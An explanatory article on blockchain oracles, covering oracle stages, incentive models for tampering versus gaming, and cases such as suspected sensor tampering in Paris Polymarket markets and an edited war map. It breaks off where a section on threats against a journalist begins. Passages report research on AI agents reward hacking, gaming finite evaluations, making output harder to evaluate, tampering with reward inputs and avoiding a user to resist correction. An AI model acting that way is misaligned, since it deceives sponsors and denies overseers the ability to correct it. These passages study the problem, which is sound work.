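# Oracle manipulation and outcome verification in automated contracts

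## How automated contracts learn what happened

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. Many smart contracts pay according to events in the outside world, such as a late flight, a candidate's election win or a fall in an asset's price below a set level. The program cannot check these events itself, so it relies on an oracle, a service that supplies outside information, and pays according to what the oracle reports. Oracle manipulation means corrupting that report, or something the report depends on, so that the money goes to the wrong party. Outcome verification refers to the methods for establishing whether the reported outcome occurred.

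### Blockchains and smart contracts

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, called nodes, maintain together. Users submit transactions, which the network groups into blocks. Each block contains a mathematical fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry would invalidate every later fingerprint, and the other nodes would reject the altered copy. No bank or registrar holds a master version. The nodes follow a shared procedure for agreeing on the next block, and in normal operation nobody can change a transaction once the network has accepted it.

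Bitcoin uses this arrangement mainly to record payments. Ethereum, launched in 2015, also stores and runs programs, called smart contracts. Each has an address to which people can send money, and its code determines where the money goes next. A smart contract is usually not a legally binding agreement. The computer scientist Nick Szabo was using the term by 1996 for agreements that hardware or software would enforce in place of the law, and he gave the vending machine as an example.

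Smart contracts are well suited to escrow, in which a party locks up money in advance and the money is released when a stated condition is met. Traditionally, a lawyer or a bank holds the funds. When a smart contract holds them, the payer cannot withdraw early or refuse to pay, and no clerk has to approve the transfer, but somebody still has to establish whether the condition was met.

### Why a contract cannot look up a web page

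Nodes check each other by running the same programs and comparing the results. This works only if the programs are deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and input always give the same output. *Oracles*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, gives the example of a contract that fetches the current exchange rate between ether, Ethereum's currency, and the dollar. The rate changes constantly, so nodes that asked a website at slightly different moments would get different figures. If one node computed 3 and another 7 from the same transaction, they could no longer agree on the state of the ledger. The website might also close or be hacked, and a node that replayed the transaction a year later would get no answer.

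*SoK: Oracles from the Ground Truth to Market Manipulation* (2021), a survey of 17 oracle systems ("SoK" stands for "systemization of knowledge"), explains that nobody can guarantee that every node in a global network has the same access to an outside source. Blockchains therefore compute only from data in the current transaction and data already stored on the ledger.

An oracle gives a contract information from outside the blockchain. A program queries the source once and sends the answer in an ordinary transaction, which the network stores so that every node reads the same figure. The nodes agree on what the oracle reported, but they would process a false report exactly as they process a true one. Because a blockchain cannot check outside facts for itself, a contract's users must trust whoever reports them. This is called the oracle problem. People generally choose a public blockchain to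 avoid depending on one trusted party, and an oracle can bring that dependence back.

*SoK: Oracles* gives several reasons not to let an oracle run the whole agreement, even though users have to trust it either way. An oracle that only supplies a fact needs less trust than one that also holds the money and carries out the terms. A respected institution may be willing to publish data even if it would never agree to operate a financial platform. Users who lose confidence in a source can often replace the oracle with less effort than rebuilding the system. These are good reasons to keep the trusted part small, but they don't remove it. A contract with faultless code will still pay the wrong person if the oracle's report is false.

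### From the event to the payout

The same survey divides an oracle's work into stages: ground truth, data source, feeder, selection of feeders, aggregation and dispute. Some systems skip a stage or combine two. Flight-delay insurance is a convenient example because the fact at issue is simple and the sums are small.

Insurers have sold such policies. AXA (2017) announced fizzy, its first insurance product on a blockchain. According to the Law Gazette, fizzy used global air traffic databases and paid automatically after a delay of more than two hours. AXA later withdrew it because too few people bought it, according to Artificial Lawyer's *AXA Scraps Fizzy Insurance Smart Contract…But Still Interested in the Tech* (2020). Etherisc, which builds blockchain insurance, set a threshold of 45 minutes for its FlightDelay policy, according to Insurance Edge's *Etherisc Launches Blockchain Backed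 Flight Delay Cover* (2022).

Suppose a passenger has a policy that pays $200 if the flight arrives more than 45 minutes late. The plane lands 40 minutes after its scheduled arrival and reaches the gate ten minutes later.

The ground truth is the fact the oracle is supposed to relay. The parties still have to agree on what their terms mean. The insurer owes the passenger $200 if "arrival" means reaching the gate, but nothing if it means touchdown. Official US statistics count a flight as on time if it reaches the gate less than 15 minutes late, according to an American Economic Association summary of research on airline delays. *SoK: Oracles* warns that small differences in what a figure represents can make honest sources disagree.

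The data source is the instrument, database, market or person that first records the fact. For a flight, it may be an airline employee who writes down the time or equipment on the aircraft that transmits it. US airlines used both methods, and some combined them, according to the presentation *Quality Disclosure and Gaming*. A commercial database then collects the times from many airlines, so what an insurer treats as its source may be a copy of another record.

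A feeder carries data from the source to the blockchain. Stephan Karpischek, a co-founder of FlightDelay, told CCN, a cryptocurrency news site, that an early version took its data from the flight database FlightStats and also paid fees to Oraclize, an oracle service. FlightStats was the source and Oraclize the feeder. The contract could receive a wrong time if FlightStats had an error that Oraclize passed on unchanged, or if Oraclize delivered a correct time incorrectly.

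When there are several possible feeders, someone has to choose which ones may report. A central operator can draw up a list, which is quick but makes the system depend on the operator. A project's token holders can vote on the list, which takes longer and gives influence to anyone who accumulates enough tokens. Or the system can admit feeders who post a bond, money they forfeit if their report proves false. One person can still enter under several names, but each extra name requires another bond.

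Aggregation combines several reports into one value. Suppose three feeders report delays of 50, 52 and 3 minutes, the last because of a typing error. The mean is 35 minutes, so the passenger would get nothing, but the median (the middle value) is 50, so a policy that uses it pays. The median protects against one stray report, but only if the other reports are correct. Feeders that all read the same database will repeat its errors, which is why Ethereum's *Oracles* page calls for variety among the sources as well as among the feeders.

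Finally, some oracles wait before finalizing an answer so that others can dispute it. *SoK: Oracles* points out that judging a dispute requires a correct answer to compare with, and that if one were readily available, it could replace the oracle. A dispute stage therefore makes sense where the better evidence is too expensive to consult every time, or where no authoritative answer exists and people have to approximate one. The flight is a case of the first kind, since an adjudicator could ask the airport for its gate log. After any dispute has ended, the contract compares 50 with 45 and sends the $200, and the blockchain itself secures only these two steps.

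### Price questions and event questions

Oracles answer two broad kinds of question for contracts. A price question is about what an asset is worth at a given time. The answer is a number that changes constantly, and the contract may need a fresh one within minutes. An event question is about whether something happened. It usually needs answering only once, so there can be time for people to argue about it, but the answer may depend on how the question is worded.

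Price questions matter most in decentralised finance (DeFi), which offers lending, trading and other financial services through smart contracts. *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi)* (2021) describes oracles as a fundamental component of these services, above all for prices. Lending contracts, for example, need prices to value collateral. The borrower may be an anonymous address that no lender could sue, so the contract requires collateral worth more than the loan. A borrower might deposit $150 of ether to borrow $100 in a token that tracks the dollar. If the ether's value falls to, say, $125, the contract lets others repay the debt and take the collateral at a discount, which is called liquidation.

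All of this depends on the reported price. If the oracle reports ether at twice its real value, the same $150 deposit counts as $300 and supports a loan of $200. The borrower can keep the $200 and abandon the deposit, and the lenders lose $50. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) presents a formal model of credit risk in which oracle error causes a shortfall for lenders. If the reported price is too low, the borrower can lose sound collateral to an unwarranted liquidation. Derivatives, which are contracts whose value follows the price of another asset, also depend on the reported price.

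Insurance claims, bets and payment for results depend on event questions. In payment for results, a sponsor sets a goal and puts money in escrow. An agent, which may be a person or an AI system, receives the money when the oracle reports that the goal has been reached. The most experience with event questions comes from prediction markets, where people trade claims on future events. A claim that pays $1 if a candidate wins, and nothing otherwise, might trade at 60 cents, which traders read as a roughly 60% chance that the candidate will win.

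Polymarket is the main example on a blockchain. The oracles described here serve its blockchain platform, not Polymarket US, a separate exchange that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates and where a regulated clearing house settles the trades. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) puts trading on the US midterm elections at $2.7 billion across Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi, compared with $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections. Trading on the 2028 presidential race had already reached about $3 billion.

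Each Polymarket question comes with rules that specify a source of evidence, an end date and how unusual cases are treated. According to Polymarket, these rules decide the outcome, whatever the market's title suggests. Polymarket uses the oracle service UMA for most events. A proposer submits an answer and posts a bond, typically $750, and the answer stands unless somebody disputes it within two hours. Repeated disputes lead to a vote by holders of UMA's token.

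Polymarket handles price questions differently. In its "up or down" markets, users bet on questions such as whether bitcoin will rise over a particular hour. These markets are settled by comparing two time-weighted average prices, which weight each price by how long it lasted. Both averages come from Chainlink, a network that supplies price data to smart contracts. Because the inputs and the comparison are fixed, nobody proposes an answer and UMA's voters have nothing to decide.

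*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructs the history of 185,550 Polymarket questions from blockchain records. It separates three steps that people often conflate. Resolution selects the outcome, settlement makes the payout enforceable against the locked collateral, and redemption is when a holder collects the payout. Among 159,447 proposed answers there were 1,604 disputes, about 1%. This low rate is consistent with most proposals being right but doesn't prove it, because a wrong answer that nobody challenges leaves the same record as a right one.

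The records also show that a question's meaning can remain unsettled while people are betting on it. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications that the questions' creators had published. In 83% of the 1,711 matches between a clarification and a request to the oracle, the clarification came after the request was created but before anyone had proposed an answer. Polymarket's policy is that a clarification cannot change the fundamental intent of a question, but deciding what that intent was takes a kind of human judgement that determining a bitcoin price rarely requires.

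### Authentic, true and to the purpose

People who call a record "verified" may mean that it is authentic, that it is true, or that it measures what the sponsor wanted. A record can pass one of these tests and fail another.

Ethereum's *Oracles* page treats data as authentic if it came from the correct source and reached the blockchain intact. A digital signature or another proof of origin lets a contract detect a forged or altered message, but it doesn't help if the source recorded the wrong information.

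Incentives can affect even an apparently plain fact, such as when a flight arrived. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes US airlines that made targeted efforts to have flights arrive just under the official 15-minute limit for delays. This behaviour correlated with staff incentive schemes and with whether the airline recorded delays by hand or automatically. The correlation does not establish that employees wrote down false times, since crews can also hurry a flight that is about to miss the limit. But it gives an insurer reason to ask who made the record, because a wrong time in an employee's log could reach the blockchain with a valid signature at every step.

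Truth is even harder to establish when the source is a group of people voting. *A Study of Blockchain Oracles* (2020) argues that such an oracle creates truth by consensus instead of transferring it from elsewhere. Participants earn their reward by predicting what the others will answer, and the contract treats the result as fact. The true answer is usually the obvious one to predict, but the arrangement doesn't guarantee that the result will be true.

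A payment can also fail to serve its purpose even when the record behind it is authentic and true. Suppose a sponsor pays an airline for punctual flights. The airline chooses its own schedule, so it can turn late arrivals into punctual ones by adding 20 minutes to the published flight time. Every recorded time would be correct, but no passenger would arrive sooner.

*Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (Song, Rolandi and colleagues, 2026) studies a physical version of this problem. Carbon markets pay landowners for carbon stored in soil, which sensors estimate from the light that the soil reflects. Seven of the eight estimation models the researchers calibrated gave higher readings on drier soil, so a landowner who dries the site before the measurement can collect money for carbon that is not there. When the researchers modelled this effect on 37,280 European soil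 samples, methods that combined readings without accounting for the drying credited up to 57% too much carbon.

The sensors in this example work correctly, and the oracle delivers what Song and colleagues call "a true reading of an engineered reality". The record is accurate about the light reflected that day but wrong about the carbon in the ground, so whether it counts as false depends on how the contract defines the outcome. The buyer loses the same money either way. Hiring more feeders to relay the readings would not help, because they would all report on the same dried soil.

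## When corrupting a report pays better than doing the work

A landowner who wants money for soil carbon can store more carbon, dry the field before the sensors take their readings, or alter a sensor. Which of these pays best depends on what each costs, how often it succeeds and what happens if somebody finds out.

### Work, gaming and tampering

Suppose a town wants cleaner river water. It puts $100,000 in escrow, and a smart contract releases the money to a contractor if the gauge at the town bridge shows pollution below an agreed level at the end of the season. The town is the sponsor, the contractor is the agent, and the contract relies on this one gauge.

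The contractor could do the work, for instance by planting strips of grass and trees beside upstream fields so that less fertiliser washes into the river.

The contractor could instead pay a factory to move its waste pipe from just above the bridge to just below it. If the law and the contract allow the move, this is gaming, a permitted action that raises the measured result without serving the sponsor's purpose. The gauge correctly shows cleaner water at the bridge, but the river receives the same waste.

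Tampering means changing the measurement or the report instead of the thing measured. A contractor who altered the gauge, or the figure it sends, would get a passing report even though the water had not changed.

Schools offer examples of both gaming and tampering. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes the worry that teachers paid by test scores will neglect curiosity and writing to drill the tested skills, which is gaming. It also mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave students answers to statewide tests in 1989 to improve her performance rating. That was tampering, because the scores no longer measured what the students knew.

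The dried soil is harder to classify. One test comes from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), a theoretical study of AI agents that maximise a reward. An agent tampers with an input if it changes how the observation relates to what it is meant to measure, beyond the range the designer intended. Drying a field changes how reflected light relates to carbon, so by this test it is tampering, even if no rule forbids it.

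The distinction between tampering and gaming matters because audits and bonds work against tampering, while gaming calls for better contract terms or a better measure. A second gauge at the bridge could expose tampering with the first, but if the factory moved its pipe, both gauges would give the same reading. The town would also have no grounds for taking a bond, because a contractor who games the contract hasn't broken its terms.

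### A model of the choice

Let P be the payment, c the cost of honest work, and q the probability that the work brings the reading below the agreed level. On average, honest work earns

qP − c.

Tampering costs d and always produces a passing report. The town detects it with probability p, in which case the contractor gets no payment and forfeits a bond, B. On average, tampering earns

(1 − p)P − pB − d.

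In the river example, P = $100,000, q = 0.6, c = $30,000, d = $5,000 and p = 0.3. Honest work earns $60,000 − $30,000 = $30,000. Without a bond, tampering earns $70,000 − $5,000 = $65,000, more than twice as much, even though the town catches 30% of tamperers.

Setting the two expressions equal gives the bond at which the contractor has no financial reason to prefer either:

B = [(1 − p − q)P + c − d] / p.

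The necessary bond here is about $117,000, more than the contractor could earn from the job. The town could instead ask for a $50,000 bond and raise the probability of detection to about 43%. The other values show that the necessary bond falls quickly as detection improves.

| Probability of detection | Bond that makes tampering and honest work pay the same |
|---|---|
| 10% | $550,000 |
| 20% | $225,000 |
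| 30% | $117,000 |
| 50% | $30,000 |
| 65% | none |

Raising the payment would make tampering even more profitable relative to honest work. Each extra dollar adds 60 cents to the average return on honest work but 70 cents to the return on tampering, because tampering succeeds more often. Without a bond, doubling the town's payment to $200,000 would increase the advantage of tampering from $35,000 to $45,000. A larger payment favours honest work only when that work is more likely to succeed than tampering is to go undetected.

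The model also assumes the contractor chooses at the start between doing the work and tampering with the gauge. In practice, a contractor might do the work, see in the last week that the reading will be too high, and only then consider tampering. By then the $30,000 is spent, and leaving the gauge alone earns nothing. Even with the $117,000 bond in place, tampering would still earn $30,000 on average. Removing that incentive takes a bond of about $217,000.

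That figure assumes the town detects the tampering before the contract pays. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (Cochinescu, 2026), a proposal for penalising contradictory records in supply chains, derives almost the same deterrence condition and also considers detection that comes too late to cancel the gain. If g is the gain from lying compared with honest reporting and p is the probability of detection, the stake must exceed g(1 − p)/p when detection cancels the gain, but g/p when the liar keeps it. When p is one half, the second stake is twice the first. Cochinescu treats the larger figure as the safer target, since a counterfeit part may be installed and paid for before anyone notices. For the river contractor whose work has failed, using the larger figure raises the bond to about $317,000.

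None of this helps if p is zero. The supply-chain scheme penalises parties whose signed claims contradict each other, so it never catches a party that lies consistently. A town with one gauge and no other evidence about the river would have much the same problem. If a contract combines several independent feeders, d also includes the cost of corrupting enough of them to change the result.

### What the model leaves out

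In the model, an honest contractor never loses the bond, but real checks make mistakes. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), a design for a network in which strangers run AI models for pay, separates the chance of an audit from the chance that an audit recognises cheating, and also counts the losses of honest workers who are wrongly flagged. If the river contractor faces a 5% chance of a false accusation that costs both payment and bond, the bond that makes honesty and cheating equally profitable rises to $152,000, and honest work earns $19,400 on average. With a high enough error rate, honest contractors would stay away and leave the job to dishonest ones.

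The prospect of repeated work can replace part of the bond. If detection would also cost the contractor $100,000 in profit from future jobs, a bond of about $17,000 is enough in the basic example. The computing network applies this by holding back workers' recent earnings as collateral. It always audits a newcomer's first job, so the opening bond can be as low as about a ninth of one payment. These audits are possible because auditors can rerun a computing job and compare the answers, which they can't do with a season on a river.

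A reputation deters only someone who cannot easily discard it. If an online agent can return under a new name, the $100,000 of future profit is not really at risk. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) models a system that sets penalties partly by how strongly it suspects an operator. In this model, returning under a new name is unprofitable exactly when the initial suspicion of newcomers exceeds a threshold. But greater suspicion may also increase the penalties an honest newcomer can expect.

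A contractor may also profit from side bets that the sponsor doesn't know about. Suppose a prediction market sells 60-cent claims that pay $1 if the river passes. An honest contractor who buys 100,000 of them breaks even on average, while one who tampers gains $40,000 if the market settles before the town detects anything. This raises the bond needed in the basic example from $117,000 to $250,000, so a town that sized the bond by its own payment would have set it far too low.

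Finally, the model assumes that the agent wants money. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes AI agents that hold funds and take paid work through smart contracts. It argues that nobody can shame, imprison or meaningfully fine such an agent, so the agent should instead stake a reputation score as collateral. This still requires the agent to care about its score. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes an incentive that does not enter the agent's decision problem as having "zero elasticity", meaning that changing the incentive does not change the agent's behaviour. A bond may still give the person or company that posted it a reason to supervise the agent, but experiments are needed to determine whether it influences the agent itself.

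### What to check and how steeply to pay

Economists studied contracts that depend on one party's word long before blockchains existed. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered two parties who want to share a risk when only one sees the outcome. The insider might be a firm owner who has taken an outsider's money for a project with an uncertain return. The outsider can learn the true return only through an audit, which is costly but always accurate.

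Townsend first proved what terms a contract needs for the owner to follow it willingly. When there is no audit, the payment must be a fixed sum, because otherwise the owner would always report whichever unaudited return required the smallest payment. When there is an audit, the payment plus the cost of the audit must be less than that fixed sum, or the owner would never ask for one.

The best of these contracts require an audit only when returns fall below some threshold. They resemble ordinary debt, in which the firm pays a fixed amount and outsiders inspect the books only if it defaults. Townsend proved that such a threshold rule is best under two sets of assumptions. In one, the cost of the audit rises smoothly with the size of the insurance payment, as when an insurer assesses a claim. In the other, the cost is fixed, the outsider is indifferent to risk, and some technical conditions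 hold.

The firm's owner gains by reporting a bad result, but the river contractor gains by reporting a good one, so the town should check readings that pass and can accept a failing report from the contractor without a check. It needn't check every pass. Townsend gave an example with two possible outcomes in which auditing at random beats auditing every low report, because the threat of an audit keeps the insider honest while the parties save on audits. He acknowledged that this limits his results about fixed audit rules. If the town ran an error-free survey after half of all passing readings, p would be 0.5 and the bond would fall to $30,000.

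Townsend also noted that if there were no limit to how severe a penalty could be, the probability of an audit could fall almost to zero. This would be difficult in practice. In the river model, with a 1% chance of detection, the contractor would have to post $6.4 million for a $100,000 job.

The assumption in Townsend's model that matters most for oracles is that audits are perfect. The insider can lie freely, but an audit always reveals the truth. *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) drops this assumption. In its model everyone sees the result, but the party with the uncertain income can falsify it at a cost. The other party has a certain income and is indifferent to risk.

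For a broad class of falsification costs, they derived the best contract that gives no reason to falsify. The transfer is constant for the lowest results, then rises by less than a dollar for each additional dollar of the result. A steeper transfer would share the risk differently, but it would also make falsifying more profitable. They found simple conditions under which this kind of contract is the best overall. In general, though, the best contract may involve some falsification except at the very highest results, which suggests that preventing all falsification can be more expensive than allowing some.

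The river contract pays nothing for a reading just above the agreed level and $100,000 for one just below it, so a small change in the reading can decide the whole payment. The airlines' 15-minute limit created a similar cutoff. The town could instead pay in steps, say $1,000 for each of 100 units of improvement. That would help if larger falsifications were harder to carry out, perhaps because they would stand out against earlier readings. It would do little against someone who could make the gauge show anything after spending $5,000 to get into it.

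### Paying for one measure among several

A measurement may be a poor basis for payment even if nobody can falsify it. Holmstrom and Milgrom modeled an agent who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the sponsor can measure. The measurements contain random error, pay rises linearly with the measured result, and the agent's private cost depends only on total effort.

Their example is a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the job is worth nothing to the owner without some of this unmeasured care, and that the builder is willing to put in a certain amount of effort without a bonus. Under these assumptions, the best contract of this form pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

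With a fixed wage, the builder doesn't mind how they divide the hours they are willing to work, so the owner can ask for a sensible mix of speed and care. With any bonus for speed, every hour spent on care costs the builder money, so they put all their effort into speed and the job becomes worthless. A penalty for speed makes the builder neglect speed instead. This fits the observation that home remodelling contracts rarely include bonuses for timely completion, although commercial building contracts often do. Commercial work is more standardised, so the client can specify and check its quality.

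The town may care about fish, smells and pollutants that the gauge doesn't detect. If so, the theorem is a reason not to base payment on the gauge alone, and a flat fee might lead to a healthier river. But the theorem assumes the agent will do some work without a bonus. The town may expect this of a local firm it knows, but has much less reason to expect it of an anonymous address, which could collect the flat fee and do nothing.

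Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the job. In their model with two agents, the sponsor should give one agent the easily measured tasks, with stronger incentives, and give the other agent the rest. The town could pay one firm by results to improve a sewage works and pay another a fixed fee to restore the banks.

They discuss manipulation of the measure briefly, in a footnote. If the agent can waste resources on manipulating it, they observe, the sponsor should weigh that waste against the extra work a bonus brings. Their conclusion is close to Lacker and Weinberg's, that incentives should be weaker when the measure can be manipulated.

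Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, extend the multitask argument to AI agents. They assume that a task has more dimensions of quality than its evaluation covers, that the agent has limited resources with diminishing returns, and that it acts as if it were pursuing a mixture of the evaluation score and the sponsor's real aims. If the score has half the weight in that mixture, the agent gives every dimension outside the evaluation half the weight the sponsor would. They prove that under these assumptions the agent puts too little effort into those dimensions, whatever training method produced it.

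This proof covers only gaming, because it treats the evaluation as fixed. Wang and Huang also conjecture, with only a partial argument, that above some level of capability an agent would start putting effort into making its output harder to evaluate, because further honest effort brings diminishing returns while the gain from weaker evaluation grows. In the river model, greater capability could lower the cost of both honest work and tampering, and could make either more likely to succeed, so capability alone does not determine which pays better.

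### Agents designed to have no reason to tamper

Bonds, audits and flatter payments all leave the agent's aims unchanged. Everitt and colleagues ask whether a designer could instead build an agent that gains nothing by tampering. They work with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that increase a numerical reward. A program called the reward function calculates the reward from information about the world.

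An agent could corrupt either the program that computes its reward or the information that program receives. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the second with a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. Everitt and colleagues say an ordinary reward-maximising agent may have reason to do either. They say "may" because their method traces which things can causally affect which others. If no path runs from the agent's actions through the reward function to its reward, the agent has no incentive to tamper with that function. A path makes an incentive possible but not certain.

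To protect the program, the designer can have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function. The agent would then gain nothing by rewriting the function, since it would still judge the result by the old one. However, it may also resist legitimate corrections. In a small simulated world, an agent is meant to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks until a user corrects it. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its current aims would always guide it neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, so it gets corrected and collects diamonds. The proof that this second agent has no reason to influence its reward function assumes that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend on the state of the world and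 not on the function's settings.

One remedy for corrupted information is to base the reward on what the agent believes. A car that had found the GPS bug would still believe it had not arrived, so it would get no reward for stopping. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's observations show how the task is going. The agent must also have no incentive to distort its own beliefs. Everitt and colleagues prove that one design meets this last requirement if the reward function is fixed and the agent's model of the world affects events only through the agent's actions.

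A smart contract with unchangeable code already protects the payment rule, so the gauge is the weak point. But the town did not build the contractor's AI agent and probably cannot inspect its beliefs. Even a belief-based design would fail if the agent's owner had told it to earn money, because the agent could falsify the reading while correctly believing that the water was still dirty and that the $100,000 was on its way. The design protects the town only if the agent's reward depends on the river's actual condition, and Everitt and colleagues leave open how to specify such a reward.

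## Tampering with the instrument or pressing the person who reports

Gamblers interfered with measurements long before blockchains existed. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*, the historian Jamie Pietruska cites an 1871 newspaper report that speculators on rainfall sometimes blocked the pipes of rain gauges. By the 1920s, betting syndicates in American cities settled wagers by the official temperatures printed in newspapers. Some bettors offered government weather officials bribes of up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly record. In St. Louis, others altered the figures while messenger boys carried them to the newspapers, so the Weather Bureau asked the papers to refuse any report with erasures.

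Refusing documents with erasures could expose a figure that someone had changed in transit, but not a false figure that a bribed official had written on a clean sheet. Digital signatures on an oracle's data have the same limit. Since November 2025, Polymarket bets have depended on a weather station whose operator suspects tampering, a war map that somebody edited without permission, and a news report that bettors tried to change with bribes and threats.

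### The Paris temperature readings

Polymarket runs daily markets on the highest temperature in Paris. Struct (2026), a site that displays Polymarket's trading data, reproduces the rules for the 14 April 2026 market. The winning answer was the highest temperature recorded at the Charles de Gaulle Airport station, in whole degrees Celsius, as shown on the website Wunderground. The market could not be resolved until the day's data were final, and later revisions would not count. France's national weather service, Météo-France, operates the station.

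The temperature reading at the airport jumped by about 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April. Each jump set the station's high for the day. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that on 15 April the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and was falling when the reading climbed from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Humidity dropped abruptly at around the same time. According to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), the analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other weather station in the area had recorded the 15 April jump.

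The markets for the two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each drew more than double the usual volume. One bettor staked $119 on 15 April that the day's high would not be 18°C, and made a profit of $21,398. Since a winning claim pays $1, that return implies an average price of about half a cent, so other traders must have thought 18°C almost certain. NPR adds that the bet was 20 times the bettor's typical wager and that the bettor later deleted the account. Published figures for 6 April differ. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* says an account less than a month old won nearly $14,000 on a $735 bet, while Mealha (2026), in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*, puts one user's profit at almost €30,000.

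Météo-France's technicians examined the data and inspected the station, and the agency then filed a criminal complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. The agency told DL News that the complaint rested partly on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". Such findings make tampering considerably more likely than an odd graph alone would, but the agency has not said publicly what they were.

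The hair dryer in the headlines is speculation from online forums, where others suggested a lighter. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that nobody had confirmed the cause. A winning bet doesn't show that the bettor was the culprit either, because a trader watching the live readings might have bought cheap claims just after the jump, before others noticed it.

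In *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice dated 17 July, France's gambling regulator, ANJ, explained its decision to block Polymarket's website. According to the notice, the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May 2026 and gave it to OFAC, the French office for combating cybercrime. ANJ still wrote only that the sensors "may have been hacked". It also criticised Polymarket for not checking its users' identities, which makes it harder to find out who placed the bets.

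Polymarket switched to the station at Paris-Le Bourget Airport from 19 April. According to Mealha, it neither cancelled the earlier contracts nor refunded the losing bets. If somebody did tamper with the sensor, the payouts still followed the rules as written, because the bets were on what the station recorded, whether or not the air over Paris reached 22°C.

The harm could have gone beyond the bettors. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist and one of the people who reported the anomaly to Météo-France, told Insurance Journal that the same readings help determine which runways an airport uses and how far apart controllers space the aircraft.

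### A correct tag on the wrong object

Many companies have proposed blockchains for tracing goods through a supply chain. Each product carries a barcode or radio tag, and the ledger stores the tag's history. *SoK* points out that the ledger cannot ensure that the right tag is on the right product, that tags and products match one to one, or that nobody moves a tag between products. Researchers call this the stapling problem.

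Suppose a merchant puts the tag from a certified bottle of olive oil on an ordinary bottle. The buyer's scanner reads a genuine tag and retrieves a genuine certificate, which nobody has altered since the certifier signed it. Only the link between the tag and the oil is false, and that link depends on the glue holding the tag to the bottle.

A sensor reading has a similar weakness. The *SoK* survey considers signatures by the source well suited to sensors, but the contract also depends on the sensor measuring ordinary Paris air. If someone changed the conditions around the sensor, the station could have signed an accurate measurement of air that did not represent the city's.

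Someone can also corrupt the instrument itself. The survey's example is Stuxnet, malware that manipulated the vibration, valve and rotor-speed sensors of Iran's nuclear centrifuges so that the system failed without an obvious warning. In either case, protection has to come from physical security or other evidence about the thing measured. Hallali told DL News that weather stations are not designed to resist deliberate interference, which is reasonable because their builders had no reason to expect it.

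### The edited war map

The Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, publishes an interactive map of the front lines in Ukraine. CryptoSlate's *How Polymarket war betting is putting civilians at risk* reports that several Polymarket contracts named this map as their main source. The Ukrainian map DeepState was the backup, and if both maps went offline, a "consensus of credible reporting" would settle the contracts. In November 2025 Polymarket had about 97 active bets on the war, with nearly $96.8 million in trading volume.

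One of these markets was on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by the middle of that month. In practice the outcome depended on a single intersection, according to NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout*. Shortly before the market resolved, the map began to show the intersection under Russian control, although there were no other signs of an advance. The market paid out as a "yes", and the advance then disappeared from the map. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* puts the amount bet at $1.3 million and the highest returns at 33,000%, which implies a price of about 0.3 cents a claim. Ukrainian forces were still fighting for the town when that article appeared.

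The Institute for the Study of War confirmed the edit but not the motive. In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), published on 17 November, it apologised for an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on the night of 15–16 November, US Eastern time, and said it had removed the edit before normal work began on the 16th. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* dates the false advance to just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November. The two accounts conflict, because that was before 6 a.m. on the 15th in Washington.

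On 18 November the institute removed a researcher's name from its website and from the credits of its daily maps. A source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired him, but the institute did not confirm this or say whether it had investigated. Militarnyi's *In November, an ISW Analyst Manipulated the Situation in Myrnohrad* acknowledges that nobody knows whether his actions were connected to the betting, though its full headline says he acted to rig bets.

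Some Polymarket users also suspect an earlier change to the map, which showed Russia taking a railway in the city of Kupiansk on 29 October, just before another market resolved. Two rival maps did not show the advance at the time. This is much weaker evidence, since honest mapmakers often disagree about a moving front line and the institute has not disowned that change.

The institute now posts a note on the map when its staff begin the day's edits, warning that the map is not yet its official assessment. When they finish, they replace the warning with a note that the changes are final. The institute told 404 Media that it strongly objected to the use of its maps to settle bets and did not consent to it.

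### The threats against Emanuel Fabian

On 10 March 2026, during the war between Israel and Iran, Emanuel Fabian of The Times of Israel reported that an Iranian missile had struck open ground outside Beit Shemesh. Nobody was hurt. He based the report on information from rescue services and on footage of a large explosion.

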